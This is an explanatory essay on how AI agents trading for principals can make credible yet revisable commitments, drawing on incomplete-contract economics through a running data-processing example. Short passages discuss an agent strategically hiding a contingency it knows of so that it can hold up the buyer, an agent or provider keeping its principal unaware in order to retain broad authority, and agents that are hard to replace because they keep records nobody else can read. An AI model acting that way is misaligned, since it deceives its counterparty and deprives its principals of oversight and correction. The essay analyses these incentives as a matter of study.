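# Revisable commitments between AI agents for contingencies nobody foresaw

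## What it means to commit and still be able to revise

A commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices so that others can rely on them. Contracts, treaties and deposits work this way, and AI agents that buy, sell and delegate work need something similar. A commitment is revisable when it comes with a stated procedure for changing, suspending or ending its terms. Such procedures matter because almost every agreement fails to cover some contingencies, which are events that bear on what the parties should do. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract.

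Suppose two AI agents are arranging a data-processing job, one acting for a buyer and the other for a supplier. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. The supplier must first spend 25 on dedicated capacity, which is set up for this buyer's data and of no use to anyone else, and then 60 to do the job. The output is worth 100 to the buyer, and the agents agree on a price of 90. If all goes to plan, the supplier nets 5 (90 less 25 less 60) and the buyer nets 10.

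After the supplier has sunk its 25, but before it starts the job, an event that neither agent had conceived of makes the agreed output useless. A variant of the job would use the same capacity, cost the same 60 and be worth the same 100. Both agents could still gain from a trade, but the contract covers only the old output.

### Why the supplier wants more than a promise

Suppose there is no surprise, and the buyer's agent has only sent a message promising to pay 90. Once the supplier has spent the 25, any price above 60 leaves it better off than walking away, so the buyer's agent can lower its offer to 65. A sensible supplier's agent accepts, and its principal loses 20. A supplier that foresees this won't spend the 25, and the joint gain of 15 is lost. Paying up front shifts the risk to the buyer, who hands over the 90 before any work is done.

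Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one side uses the other's sunk investment or binding obligation to extract better terms. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that could be built next to a coal mine and burn its coal for decades. Because the mine could later demand better terms, the plant's owners may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and accept the extra transport. AI agents pose a further problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) notes that when costs come early and benefits late, a promise from an agent that someone can start up and shut down at will may be no more than cheap talk.

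Better information does not solve this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know everything about the game, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that the dilemma disappears if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other then strictly prefers to cooperate. An unconditional pledge to cooperate would not work, since the other player could exploit it by defecting. The buyer's promise is also conditional, because the buyer pays 90 if the supplier delivers and nothing otherwise.

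Language models seem to need such help. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four social dilemmas of this kind. When each game was played only once, the recent models almost always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity. When the models could first sign contracts that attached payments to actions, they recovered about 80% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought.

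### What makes a commitment credible

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back is impossible or would leave one worse off, and calls it credible when others believe the agent will follow through. Because others can be fooled, in this report a commitment is credible only when they have good reason to expect the agent to follow through. Several devices can give them that reason.

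The most familiar way to enforce a commitment is through a court or a platform that can punish a breach. A court has little hold on the agent itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person liable for a breach, and that even if it did, a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care. The people or companies behind the agent may still be liable, so a lawsuit over the data-processing job would bind the two principals, provided that each can find the other and the sum at stake justifies the expense. Platforms are cheaper, and they can demand business credentials, keep transaction records and expel members who cheat.

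Escrow takes the money out of both parties' hands. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a case very close to the running example, in which one agent hires another for a computation. The hiring agent deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. The performing agent submits a cryptographic proof of completion, and the program checks it and releases the payment. Ciliberto and his co-authors go further by putting the agent itself inside a sealed environment that requires a machine-checkable proof before every action. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa, with a budget of 2,000 euros and a separate 300 euros in escrow. Neither side has to trust the other's agent or know its goals, because the agency gets the 300 euros when its agent proves that the bookings and the visa exist,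 and the family gets the money back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

This kind of enforcement ensures exact performance of the written terms, which is also its weakness. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". An escrow program for the data-processing job would pay out 90 on proof of the agreed output, even if that output was useless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a second limit, which is that a smart contract can act only on facts that reach it through a reliable digital source. Such a source can show that a file has arrived, but may not be able to show whether the file is still useful to the buyer.

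Readable source code is a commitment device that people lack. If each agent can inspect the program the other will run, it can see what the other will do and make its own conduct depend on it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an agent may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that the other side may change it afterwards. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay that classifies the commitment mechanisms open to advanced AI, raises a deeper difficulty. Early writing on the subject assumed orderly minds with legible goals, but present systems come out of large-scale training and may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are.

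Reputation works by giving an agent something to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, have modelled when that is enough. An agent handles business of volume v and earns a fee f on each unit. It can instead cheat once, keep a share θ of everything in its hands, and pay a cost r to start again. If the market requires a stake, cheating also forfeits s per unit. Cheating then brings in, over and above what honest service would earn in the same period,

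(θ − f − s) × v − r + k

where k is what honest service would have cost in effort and tied-up capital. Against this the agent has to set the future business it loses. The awkward part is that a good name attracts business, so it raises v. Whenever θ exceeds f + s, a better reputation makes the agent more tempted to cheat at the same time as it gives it more to protect. Larger stakes reduce the temptation, though they also make honest work dearer.

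The last device is delegation to a bound successor, in which an agent hands the decision to another agent whose goals or instructions already favour keeping the deal. Firms do something like this when they make a manager responsible for staying in a market rather than for profit, which changes how the manager will respond to a rival's threats. But the handover also has to be credible, and a successor as complicated as its maker is no easier to understand.

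### Where AI agents are stronger than people, and where weaker

The clearest advantage AI agents have over human negotiators is that they can credibly promise to forget. An inventor who shows an idea to a buyer cannot take it back, so the buyer can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into tamper-resistant hardware, where the agents examine the invention and bargain over it. If they reach no deal, the hardware deletes the whole session. This protects secrets only up to a certain value, because hardware providers could collude to steal a sufficiently valuable one. The limit depends on how many providers would have to collude, how likely they are to be caught and the penalty they would face. Unlike a person, an AI delegate can also run in an environment that both parties have checked and be built for a single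 negotiation.

AI agents look weakest on reputation. Reputation attaches to an identity, and an operator can delete an agent that has cheated and launch a copy under a new name, which makes r small in the model. The operator can also run many identities at once and have them praise each other. Software agents need not have these problems, because an agent tied to a known firm relies on the firm's reputation, and the firm bears the consequences of what the agent does. But even records that nobody has tampered with may support less cooperation than expected. When Tewolde and colleagues showed models their partners' past conduct, the models recovered only 23% to 32% of the gain from cooperation, although in theory such records can sustain full cooperation as well as contracts can.

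Someone else can also shut an AI agent down, a weakness that people mostly do not share. Chan and colleagues remark that if a commitment is a change to an agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the user can get around it by shutting the agent down. Even if the buyer's agent cannot go back on the 90, the supplier is not safe if the buyer can switch that agent off and send a new one. For most purposes, a commitment is of little use unless it binds the principal or puts the principal's money out of reach.

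### Four ways to revise

When the unforeseen event affects the data-processing job, someone has to decide what happens next. Hart recalls that in 1983 he and Sanford Grossman arrived at the question of who has the right to decide what an incomplete contract leaves out. Agreements between agents can answer this question in four ways, and many will combine them.

Both parties may have to consent to a revision, which makes it a renegotiation, the replacement of agreed terms with new ones that everyone accepts. The two agents could swap the old output for the variant at whatever price they can agree on. Each has a veto, so the bargain depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens if they fail to agree. The bargaining model in *NDAI Agreements* illustrates this. Say an invention is worth 100 if the two sides trade and 40 to the seller alone. If they split the gain from trading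 equally, the seller gets 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70. If the seller's fallback rises to 60, it gets 80 for the same invention. In the data-processing job, the agents would reach very different bargains over the same variant if the default were that the old terms stand and the buyer owes 90 for something it cannot use than if the deal lapsed and the supplier were left with its 25 of idle capacity.

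Alternatively, an escape clause could let one party, such as the buyer, cancel without the other's agreement by paying a fixed fee. This is especially useful for unforeseen events because the clause need not describe the event that triggers it, although someone still has to set the fee before knowing what the event will be. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal across organisational boundaries, recommends a related measure for high-value commitments, a cancellation period during which a party can contest or unwind the deal.

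A third possibility is that the commitment's own program changes course. The supplier's program might contain a rule to deliver a different output whenever the buyer's program would accept the same switch, so nobody has to decide at the time. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help with incomplete contracts in this way, by carrying out actions on conditions too complex for a written clause. But the rule has to detect the new situation, which its author did not foresee either.

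A third party can also decide. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in February 2026, has an evaluator who rules on whether a job is complete and so whether the escrow goes to the provider or back to the client. This evaluator only applies the agreed terms, as does the expert model that rates hotels in the travel contract. Neither could require the variant in place of the agreed output, but an arbitrator with authority to rewrite the job could. Chan and his co-authors discuss an intermediate power, the rollback, in which an outside party undoes a transaction, for instance after finding that one agent manipulated the other into it. The drawback they note is that users who can count on a rollback have less reason to monitor their agents.

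### Why room to adapt costs trust

Each of these procedures gives one party a way out of the original terms, and the other has to consider when that party will use it. Suppose a contract lets the buyer cancel free of charge if the output becomes useless, and the buyer's own agent decides whether it has. The supplier gains 5 if the deal goes through and loses 25 if the buyer cancels once the capacity is in place. The supplier should refuse to start if it puts the chance of cancellation above one in six. It loses the same amount whether the buyer cancels honestly or because it found a cheaper offer.

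Taking that freedom away restores the supplier's confidence but creates a different danger. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand over more control than is wise. Their extreme case is Perimeter, the Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was dead. They also mention the Red Lobster restaurant chain, whose endless shrimp offer has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy. Customers could adapt to the offer, but the chain had committed itself not to change it in response. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly and openly when circumstances change, though the ability to renegotiate brings back some of the doubt that the commitment was meant to remove.

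The buyer has to make a calculation like the supplier's. If the contract is strictly enforced, the buyer gains 10 when the output keeps its value and loses 90 when it does not, so it should refuse to sign if it thinks the chance of the output becoming useless is above one in ten. This is easy enough for a risk the buyer can name, but its agent could not estimate the probability of the event that actually happened, because it had never thought of that event.

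## What counts as unforeseen, and when it matters

A contract can fail to cover an event for several reasons, only one of which is that nobody thought of it. Economists have often called all such events "unforeseen". The differences matter because a procedure that handles one kind of gap may be useless for another.

### Grades of foresight

Events are easiest to handle when the parties foresee them and write them into the contract. If the buyer's agent knows that its principal may switch to a new file format, the data-processing contract can require the supplier to deliver in whichever format is current, at the same price of 90.

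Parties also leave out events they do foresee, because there are too many to write down. Rasmusen (2001) argues in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* that the effort of reading clauses matters just as much as the effort of writing them. An extra clause may benefit both sides or only the side that proposed it, so the other side has to decide how closely to examine it. AI agents read and draft quickly, which should weaken this reason for leaving events out, although faster drafting also produces more clauses to check.

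Sometimes the parties cannot describe an event but can still estimate its effects on them. The two agents might estimate a one-in-ten chance that the agreed output will turn out useless, and expect that some other output, which they cannot yet specify, would then be worth 100 and cost 60. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, insists that such an event is indescribable, not unforeseen. His example is a research contract. Nobody can specify an invention before making it, but both sides can imagine techniques numbered 1 to n and expect one to be valuable and the rest worthless.

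Finally, at least one party may not have thought of the event. Only this kind of event is unforeseen in the strict sense, and the surprise in the running example was one. An agent has no probability or payoff for an event it hasn't thought of.

A court may be unable to verify an event even if the parties foresaw it. A clause about useless output would be of little use if the court, like the escrow program, could not tell whether the output was useless. Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did, and that the ideal contracts of economic theory depend on perfect and costless enforcement.

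### Contracting on payoffs

Much of the literature on incomplete contracts started from the claim that parties cannot describe the future well enough to contract on it. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged this claim in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* with what economists now call the irrelevance theorem. Under certain conditions, parties who can put probabilities on their future payoffs can do as well as if they could describe the events themselves. The parties ultimately care only about payoffs, so they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them, though it is difficult to get each side to do this truthfully.

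Maskin and Tirole mention a very simple contract that does this in a special case. After the event, the seller describes a good. The buyer either accepts it and pays a price fixed in advance, or refuses it and pays nothing, and the two may not deal with each other in any other way. In the data-processing job, the supplier's agent would name an output after the event. The buyer's agent would refuse the old output, which is now worthless, but would pay 90 for the variant, which is worth 100. The supplier's agent would therefore name the variant to get the 90. Neither agent would have to describe the event or the variant beforehand, and the supplier could safely spend its 25.

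A fixed price is enough here because some output was always going to be worth 100 and cost 60. If the variant turned out to be worth only 80, the buyer would refuse to pay 90 for it, even though it costs 60 to make. The price would then have to depend on the actual value and cost, which a court cannot observe. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a mechanism, a sequence of moves that the contract requires the parties to make, that reveals both.

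Once the event has happened and both agents know the value and the cost, the buyer's agent announces the value and the supplier's agent announces the cost. If neither objects, the supplier delivers the output that suits the new circumstances, at

price = announced value + announced cost + k

where k is a constant that the agents set when they sign. With k at −70, truthful announcements of 100 and 60 give the familiar price of 90. The formula looks odd, but it gives the supplier the whole benefit of anything its investment adds to the value of the output, so the supplier has every reason to invest the right amount. In Maskin's model the buyer also invests, to bring the supplier's cost down, and the formula gives the buyer the whole benefit of that.

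The formula also gives the buyer a reason to lie, because announcing a value of 80 lowers the price to 70. The supplier may therefore challenge the announcement, and the buyer must then immediately pay the supplier a fine f, say 30. Next the supplier offers the buyer two options, chosen so that a buyer with the announced value would prefer the first and a buyer with the true value would prefer the second. Here the options could be to go without the output or to take it at 90. The buyer would go without if it valued the output at 80, but its true value is 100, so it takes the output and exposes the lie. If the buyer goes without, the challenge has failed, and the supplier must pay 2f, or 60, to an outsider.

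| | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 100, no challenge | 10 | 5 |
| Buyer announces 80, no challenge | 30 | −15 |
| Buyer announces 80, supplier challenges | −20 | 35 |
| Buyer announces 100, supplier challenges | −30 | −55 |

The supplier gains 50 by challenging a lie and loses 60 by challenging the truth. No pair of options would let it successfully challenge a truthful buyer, because the announced value and the true value are the same. So the supplier challenges only when the buyer has lied. A buyer that can work this out tells the truth, because honesty earns it 10 and lying loses it 20. The buyer can challenge an inflated cost in the same way. If both sides reason like this, neither lies, so there are no challenges or fines.

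Maskin does not suggest that anyone uses such a contract, though he notes that auctions and options often follow similar logic. He and Tirole also found a way to avoid running most of the procedure. One side first proposes a single action and a payment, and the other either accepts or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. Both can see how the full procedure would end, so the proposer offers roughly that outcome and the other side accepts. In the data-processing job, the supplier's agent would propose the variant at 90, and the two would never discuss anything else.

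### What the theorem assumes

Maskin and Tirole's argument depends mainly on the premise that parties can forecast their payoffs. They defend it by pointing out that the models they criticise already assume it, since the parties in those models decide how much to invest by calculating expected payoffs, which they could not do if they had no idea what those payoffs might be. This is a fair criticism of the models, but it does not show that real parties can make the calculation. Maskin concedes that this "may well be too much to expect", and suggests that limits on people's reasoning might explain incomplete contracts better, if anyone could model those limits properly.

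The simple contract would have worked despite the unforeseen event in the running example, because it let the supplier name any output. But an agent that was sure it wanted the old output had no reason to ask for such a contract, and it could not have known that 90 would still be a sensible price.

Maskin and Tirole also assume that the parties start with the same probabilities and that both learn everything relevant after the event. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the theorem holds without these assumptions. The mechanism described above does need shared knowledge, because the supplier can catch a false claim of 80 only if it knows that the output is worth 100 to the buyer, and many buyers keep that number private.

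Courts have less to do under the theorem than in an ordinary dispute, but they must still be able to check whether a given action is feasible, so that neither side can list impossible outputs or leave out possible ones. For the data-processing job, a test run on the dedicated capacity would probably show whether an output is possible.

The least obvious condition is what Maskin and Tirole call welfare-neutrality. Roughly, if two situations differ only in ways that affect nobody's preferences, the contract has to treat them alike. Their example of how this can fail is a worker who makes a widget. Hard work makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. The widget comes out blue if the worker worked hard and red otherwise, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can describe colours in advance, they can pay the worker only if the widget is blue, and the worker bears no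 risk from bad luck with quality. If they cannot, pay has to depend on quality, and the worker bears that risk. No mechanism played afterwards can recover the colour, because mechanisms work by observing which options people prefer, and the colour does not affect anyone's preferences.

Describing events in advance therefore matters most when an event is evidence of how someone behaved. Suppose that careless processing leaves a pattern in the supplier's logs that does not affect the output's value. The agents could make payment depend on this pattern if they could describe it at the outset, but otherwise they would have no way to add it as a condition later. Maskin and Tirole say that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they know of satisfy their conditions, but acknowledge that the standard model of an employer who cannot observe a worker's effort does not.

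### Splitting the fine

The objection that drew the most attention is that the parties would renegotiate the fines. The fine of 60 for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because if it went to the buyer, a buyer that had lied would refuse the output, giving up a gain of 10 to collect 60. But if the money is about to go to an outsider, both agents would rather cancel that part of the contract and split the money. Half of 60 is still more than 10, so a buyer that had lied would again refuse the output and make an honest challenge fail.

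Renegotiation also undermines the simple contract. The buyer's agent can refuse the variant and pretend it is useless. By then the supplier has spent its 25, but making the variant would still cost only 60 and create 100 of value. If the agents split that gain of 40 equally, the price is 80 and the supplier loses 5 overall, so it would not have invested. Tirole finds the same pattern in his research contract, where the possibility of renegotiation guarantees the buyer at least half of an invention's value.

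Ilya Segal (1999) and Hart and Moore, in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999), built models with a vast number of possible states. In these models, parties who cannot rule out renegotiation do no better with a mechanism than with no contract at all. Hart and Moore presented their model as the rigorous foundation that critics had found missing.

Maskin and Tirole replied that it isn't obvious why rational parties could not bar renegotiation. People already set up irrevocable trusts. Two firms could register their contract publicly and carry out the mechanism before an arbitrator. They could also add a clause letting either firm collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract, which would give each a reason to report any side deal. Oliver Hart pointed out that the parties might still get around the first contract by trading through a middleman. Maskin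 and Tirole agreed that renegotiation is pervasive in practice, and that nobody had a theory of why fully rational parties would allow it.

Maskin's other answer allows renegotiation but changes the fine. Instead of paying 60 to an outsider, a supplier whose challenge fails must gamble with the buyer, winning or losing some large sum g, say 1,000, with equal probability. The gamble is worth nothing on average, so a buyer that is indifferent to risk gains nothing by making an honest challenge fail, and takes the output. For a supplier that dislikes risk, the gamble is a punishment, and the parties can make it as harsh as they like by raising g. The gamble has to be settled instantly, before anyone can call it off, so Maskin imagines a computer that does this the moment the buyer presses a key.

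The agents could still agree to cancel the gamble before the buyer chooses. But a supplier that had challenged falsely would have to pay the buyer to consent, and if g is large enough, this would leave the supplier worse off than if it had not challenged. A supplier that had challenged honestly would refuse to cancel, because the gamble gives the buyer a reason to choose honestly.

This works as a reply to Segal and to Hart and Moore, because their models assume that nobody minds risk. It is less convincing as a contract someone might sign, because the whole job produces a joint gain of 15, and a supplier that misread the buyer's position once could lose 1,000.

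### Whether AI agents could run such contracts

Maskin and Tirole were not writing about AI agents, so applying their work to agents is inference. Some of the practical objections look weaker for agents. Agents can run a procedure with many stages with almost no effort, and a smart contract could hold the deposits, carry out the challenge and make the draw at once. A program that accepts no amendments would also stop the agents from renegotiating inside it.

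It would not stop their principals from making a deal outside it, perhaps through other agents, which is the problem of Hart's middleman again. The random fine has other problems. If it can be collected only from escrow, both sides would have to lock up 1,000 for a job that brings them 15 between them. It also does not work on a party that cares only about the average result, as an agent that signs thousands of small contracts for a large firm should. Truth-telling also depends on each side expecting the other to think several moves ahead, which a designer would have to test.

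The larger obstacle is forecasting payoffs. An AI agent may well foresee more contingencies than a human negotiator would, and the theorem may then apply to those additional events. But the agent cannot forecast payoffs for events it has not foreseen.

### When the list of possibilities grows

An event that nobody has thought of differs from one that people have considered and given a probability of zero, and the two can lead to different behaviour. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) gives an example from insurance. A buyer expects a certain loss, L, and is willing to pay a premium of L to insure against it. An insurer then offers a policy that covers both L and a larger loss, H, and the buyer is willing to pay more because reading the policy made her aware of H. If she had already considered H and thought it impossible, she would not pay extra to cover it.

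Standard probability theory has no good account of this step. Ordinary Bayesian updating rules possibilities out and scales up the probabilities of those that remain, but an agent that discovers a new possibility has to make room for it. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposed a rule under which the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink in the same proportion. Suppose the buyer's agent gave the file an 80% chance of arriving on time, a 16% chance of arriving late and a 4% chance of arriving corrupted. It then learns that the output might become useless and gives this a 10% chance. The old figures fall to 72%, 14.4% and 3.6%, so arriving on time is still five times as likely as arriving late.

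The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility. Both 10% and 50% would satisfy it. But anyone drafting a contract needs that number, as the buyer does to apply its one-in-ten limit.

The philosophers Steele and Stefansson accept that the rule is compelling under its advocates' assumptions, but deny that rationality requires it in general. In the data-processing job, for example, the rule could go wrong if the agent discovers that a regulator might restrict this kind of data. Late delivery may then become more likely relative to delivery on time, in which case the agent should not keep the old ratio of five to one.

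Some economists have also modeled decision makers who expect to discover things they cannot now imagine, and who assign a probability and a value to the discovery. Such an agent could not name the event that will upset its contract, but it could decide that protection against surprises was worth paying for. The models of strategic silence mostly assume a more naive party, who is unaware of some contingencies and does not realize that it has missed any.

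### Knowing and not telling

Suppose now that the supplier's agent knew about the event all along. It puts the chance of the event at 20% and knows that the variant would be the right output if the event happened. The buyer's agent has thought of neither the event nor the variant. If the supplier's agent mentions both, the two agents can write the variant into the contract at the same price of 90, and the supplier earns 5 and the buyer 10 whether or not the event happens.

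If it says nothing, they sign for the old output only. Four times in five nothing goes wrong, and the gains are again 5 and 10. Otherwise the buyer owes 90 for something useless unless the supplier agrees to switch. Switching is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the supplier nothing extra. If they split that gain equally, the buyer pays another 50, or 140 in all. The supplier then earns 55 and the buyer loses 40. On average,

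supplier: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 55 = 15

buyer: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0

By keeping quiet, the supplier has taken the buyer's entire expected gain of 10, a hold-up it could plan before signing. The supplier cannot easily sell what it knows either, because describing the variant tells the buyer that it may be needed. The supplier would pay up to 10 to learn of the event first, and a buyer that suspected something would have reason to spend money looking for it. Since the joint gain is 15 in both cases, this spending would affect only how the two divide it.

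In Filiz-Ozbay's own example, a woman owns something worth 10 that will suffer damage of 8.79 with a probability of 1%, or 9 with a probability of 99%. She has thought only of the first, so she believes it is certain and accepts when the insurer offers to cover it for a premium of 8.79. The insurer pays out 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, she bears the loss of 9 on top of the premium. Filiz-Ozbay shows that the insurer will not disclose the second risk in any equilibrium where the buyer can explain the offer as the most profitable one for the insurer.

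Disclosure can also be a way to exploit someone. In another of her examples, the buyer knows of a possible loss of 100, and the insurer points out a possible loss of 900. Nothing tells the buyer that the true probability of the larger loss is 1%. If she decides it is 99%, she will pay a premium of 895.96 for full cover that costs the insurer 108 on average. A more suspicious buyer would ask why the insurer mentioned the larger loss. If it were 99% likely, the insurer would expect to make only about 4 by covering it, and could have made 99 by keeping quiet and selling cover for the smaller loss, so it would have had no reason to bring it up. An AI agent could run the same check whenever a counterparty volunteers a new risk.

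The better-informed side may also want to speak up to influence the other's behaviour. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster 2012) studies a firm owner who knows that a product might harm customers and force a recall, and who is hiring a manager who has never thought of this. If the owner says nothing, the contract can pay the manager the minimum if there is a recall, and the manager will not ask to be compensated for a risk he is unaware of. If the owner mentions it, the manager wants more pay, but the owner can use a recall as evidence of whether the manager has been careful. When the owner can observe effort directly, silence is always best. When he cannot, he gains most by revealing events that are improbable but are strong evidence of whether the manager made an effort. By this reasoning, the buyer in the data-processing job might warn the supplier about a rare kind of data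 leak that only carelessness makes likely, but not mention a common problem that nobody can prevent.

Auster also finds that, under fairly mild conditions, the contract gives the unaware manager no reason for suspicion, because the owner would have chosen the same contract if the manager's picture of the world had been complete. An agent that checks the terms for signs of a trap may therefore find none.

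Related models differ in what the less informed party is missing. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012), a worker is unaware of some of her own possible actions, and the employer may prefer to keep her unaware if what she does by default is good enough. *Rationalizable screening and disclosure under unawareness* (2023) considers a procurement buyer who has not conceived of some of the costs a supplier might have. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Zhao finds that less aware investors tend to delegate a larger set of projects to an expert, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware. Similarly, if a principal gives an AI agent broad authority because the principal does not know what could go wrong, an agent or provider that benefits from that authority could have more reason to keep the principal unaware.

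A catch-all clause gives little protection. Filiz-Ozbay considers an insurance policy with a clause excluding anything the policy does not specify. If the policy already mentions everything the buyer has thought of, she thinks the clause excludes nothing and ignores it, but the insurer knows exactly what it excludes.

Competition helps more. In Filiz-Ozbay's model, if several insurers know all the risks, there is always an equilibrium in which each of them discloses everything and offers full cover at cost. In other equilibria the buyer may remain unaware, unless one of the missing risks is bad enough compared with those she knows. Auster's explanation is that once competition has squeezed profits, a rival can win the whole market by revealing one more contingency. The buyer's agent in the data-processing job could use competition with little effort by asking several suppliers for bids and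 comparing the risks they mention. It would learn nothing about the event from suppliers that were also unaware of it, and suppliers whose agents all run on the same model may well have the same gaps.

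## Changing the terms by mutual consent, and the hold-up problem

When something happens that a contract does not cover, the parties can agree on new terms. The main attraction of renegotiation is that the parties need not have foreseen the event. In the data-processing job, both agents can see after the event that they should switch to the variant. But they still have to agree on a price, which depends on what happens if they fail to agree.

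### Bargaining from the default outcome

If the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally, as in the example of the invention,

each side's payoff = its default payoff + half of the joint gain

The equal split is a convention, but some theory supports it. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and both lose value the longer they take to agree. If they are equally patient, they end up close to an equal split.

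Suppose the old contract binds. If the two sides leave it unchanged, the buyer loses 90, because it owes the full price for something it cannot use, and the supplier gains 30, because it collects 90 and spends 60 making the useless output. Their joint loss is 60. The variant is worth 100 and costs 60 to make, so it would give them a joint gain of 40. Switching therefore improves their joint result by 100, and each side takes 50. As in the case where the supplier kept quiet about the event, the buyer pays 140 and ends at −40, while the supplier ends at +80, or +55 after its sunk 25. The buyer is right to pay more than the variant is worth, because it would lose 90 by refusing.

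Now suppose that either side can cancel without paying a penalty. Each side gets zero if they fail to agree on new terms, so renegotiation gives each side 20 and sets the price at 80. This is the same price that undermined Maskin and Tirole's simple contract, because a supplier who spends 25 to gain 20 loses 5. The buyer can get this price by threatening to cancel, even if nothing unforeseen happens, so the supplier never spends the 25.

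Both cases are hold-ups. Under rigid terms the supplier exploits the buyer's binding obligation, and under loose terms the buyer exploits the supplier's sunk investment. The loose terms do more damage here because they prevent the job from happening, whereas the rigid terms hurt the buyer only if the event occurs. A buyer that assigns the event probability p expects to make 10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p, which is positive as long as p is below one in five. Without renegotiation, p had to be below one in ten, so even a buyer that expects to be exploited has more reason to sign if it can renegotiate.

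Renegotiation can seem purely harmful when the parties foresee the relevant events. Kultti's lecture notes, *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2* (2005), give the usual argument. The parties can anticipate the result of any renegotiation, so if they could rule renegotiation out, they could write that result into the original contract and lose nothing. They could also use threats that renegotiation would otherwise undo. Kultti compares the problem to a banking crisis in which some of those involved knew that someone would save them.

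This argument fails when the event is unforeseen. The two agents could not have written down in advance what they would agree about an output that neither had thought of, and a ban on renegotiation would have left them with a joint loss of 60 instead of a joint gain of 40.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

So far the contract has determined the default. Often the contract does not cover the matter, and then someone must have the right to decide. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that owning an asset means having that right. An owner can give away specific rights by contract, such as the right to have a printing press produce a certain number of copies, but keeps every right the contract does not mention. Grossman and Hart call the rights the owner keeps the residual rights of control.

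In Grossman and Hart's example, a publisher has a contract with a printer and then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract does not provide for one, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the press. If the printer owns it, he can refuse, and he will want a good share of the profit for agreeing. If the publisher owns it, the printer has much less to bargain with. The extra run happens in both cases, because Grossman and Hart assume the two sides have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost. Ownership affects how they divide the profit, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

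Hart describes a similar gap in a contract between a power plant and a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later ash turns out to be the one that matters, and high-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The contract allows the mine to supply high-ash coal, so it can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal. If the plant owned the mine, it could order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refused.

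But buying the mine gives its manager less reason to come up with ideas for running it. Now an employee, she needs permission to try them out, and the owner can take part of what they earn. Grossman and Hart argue that a promise by the owner to interfere only when it is useful would not be enforceable, because residual rights are by definition the ones that nobody could specify in advance.

Suppose that in the data-processing job the buyer pays the 25 and owns the asset, which is the dedicated capacity, while the supplier only runs it, and either side may walk away. If any competent operator could take over, the buyer can get the variant made for 60 and keep the whole joint gain of 15. But if only this supplier knows how to run the job, it can demand half of the 40, and the buyer loses 5. Hart makes the same point about the mine, which is not worth much to the power plant if the mine's manager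 is indispensable. Firms can often replace one AI agent with another that runs on the same model, so owning the hardware, data and access credentials may protect a firm more against an agent than against a human expert. An agent would be harder to replace if it had built up records of the job that nobody else could read.

The supplier can also protect itself by making its investment less specialised. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) compares a researcher on a fixed salary with one who owns what he invents. The researcher who owns his invention can charge more if it is better, so he has more reason to make it good. He has less reason to tailor it to one firm, because other possible uses strengthen his bargaining position. If the supplier's capacity could earn 10 elsewhere, its default under free cancellation would be 10 instead of zero. The gain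 from trading with the buyer would fall to 30, and the supplier would get 10 plus half of that gain, or 25 in total, which just covers its cost of 25.

The hold-up problem would matter little if outsiders could verify the investment, because one side could then, as Hart notes, compensate the other in advance. If the buyer paid 10 as soon as the supplier had set up the capacity, free cancellation would leave the buyer with 10 and the supplier with 5, as in the original deal. An escrow program could probably confirm that a certain amount of computing capacity exists. Confirming that the supplier has fitted that capacity carefully to the buyer's data would be harder.

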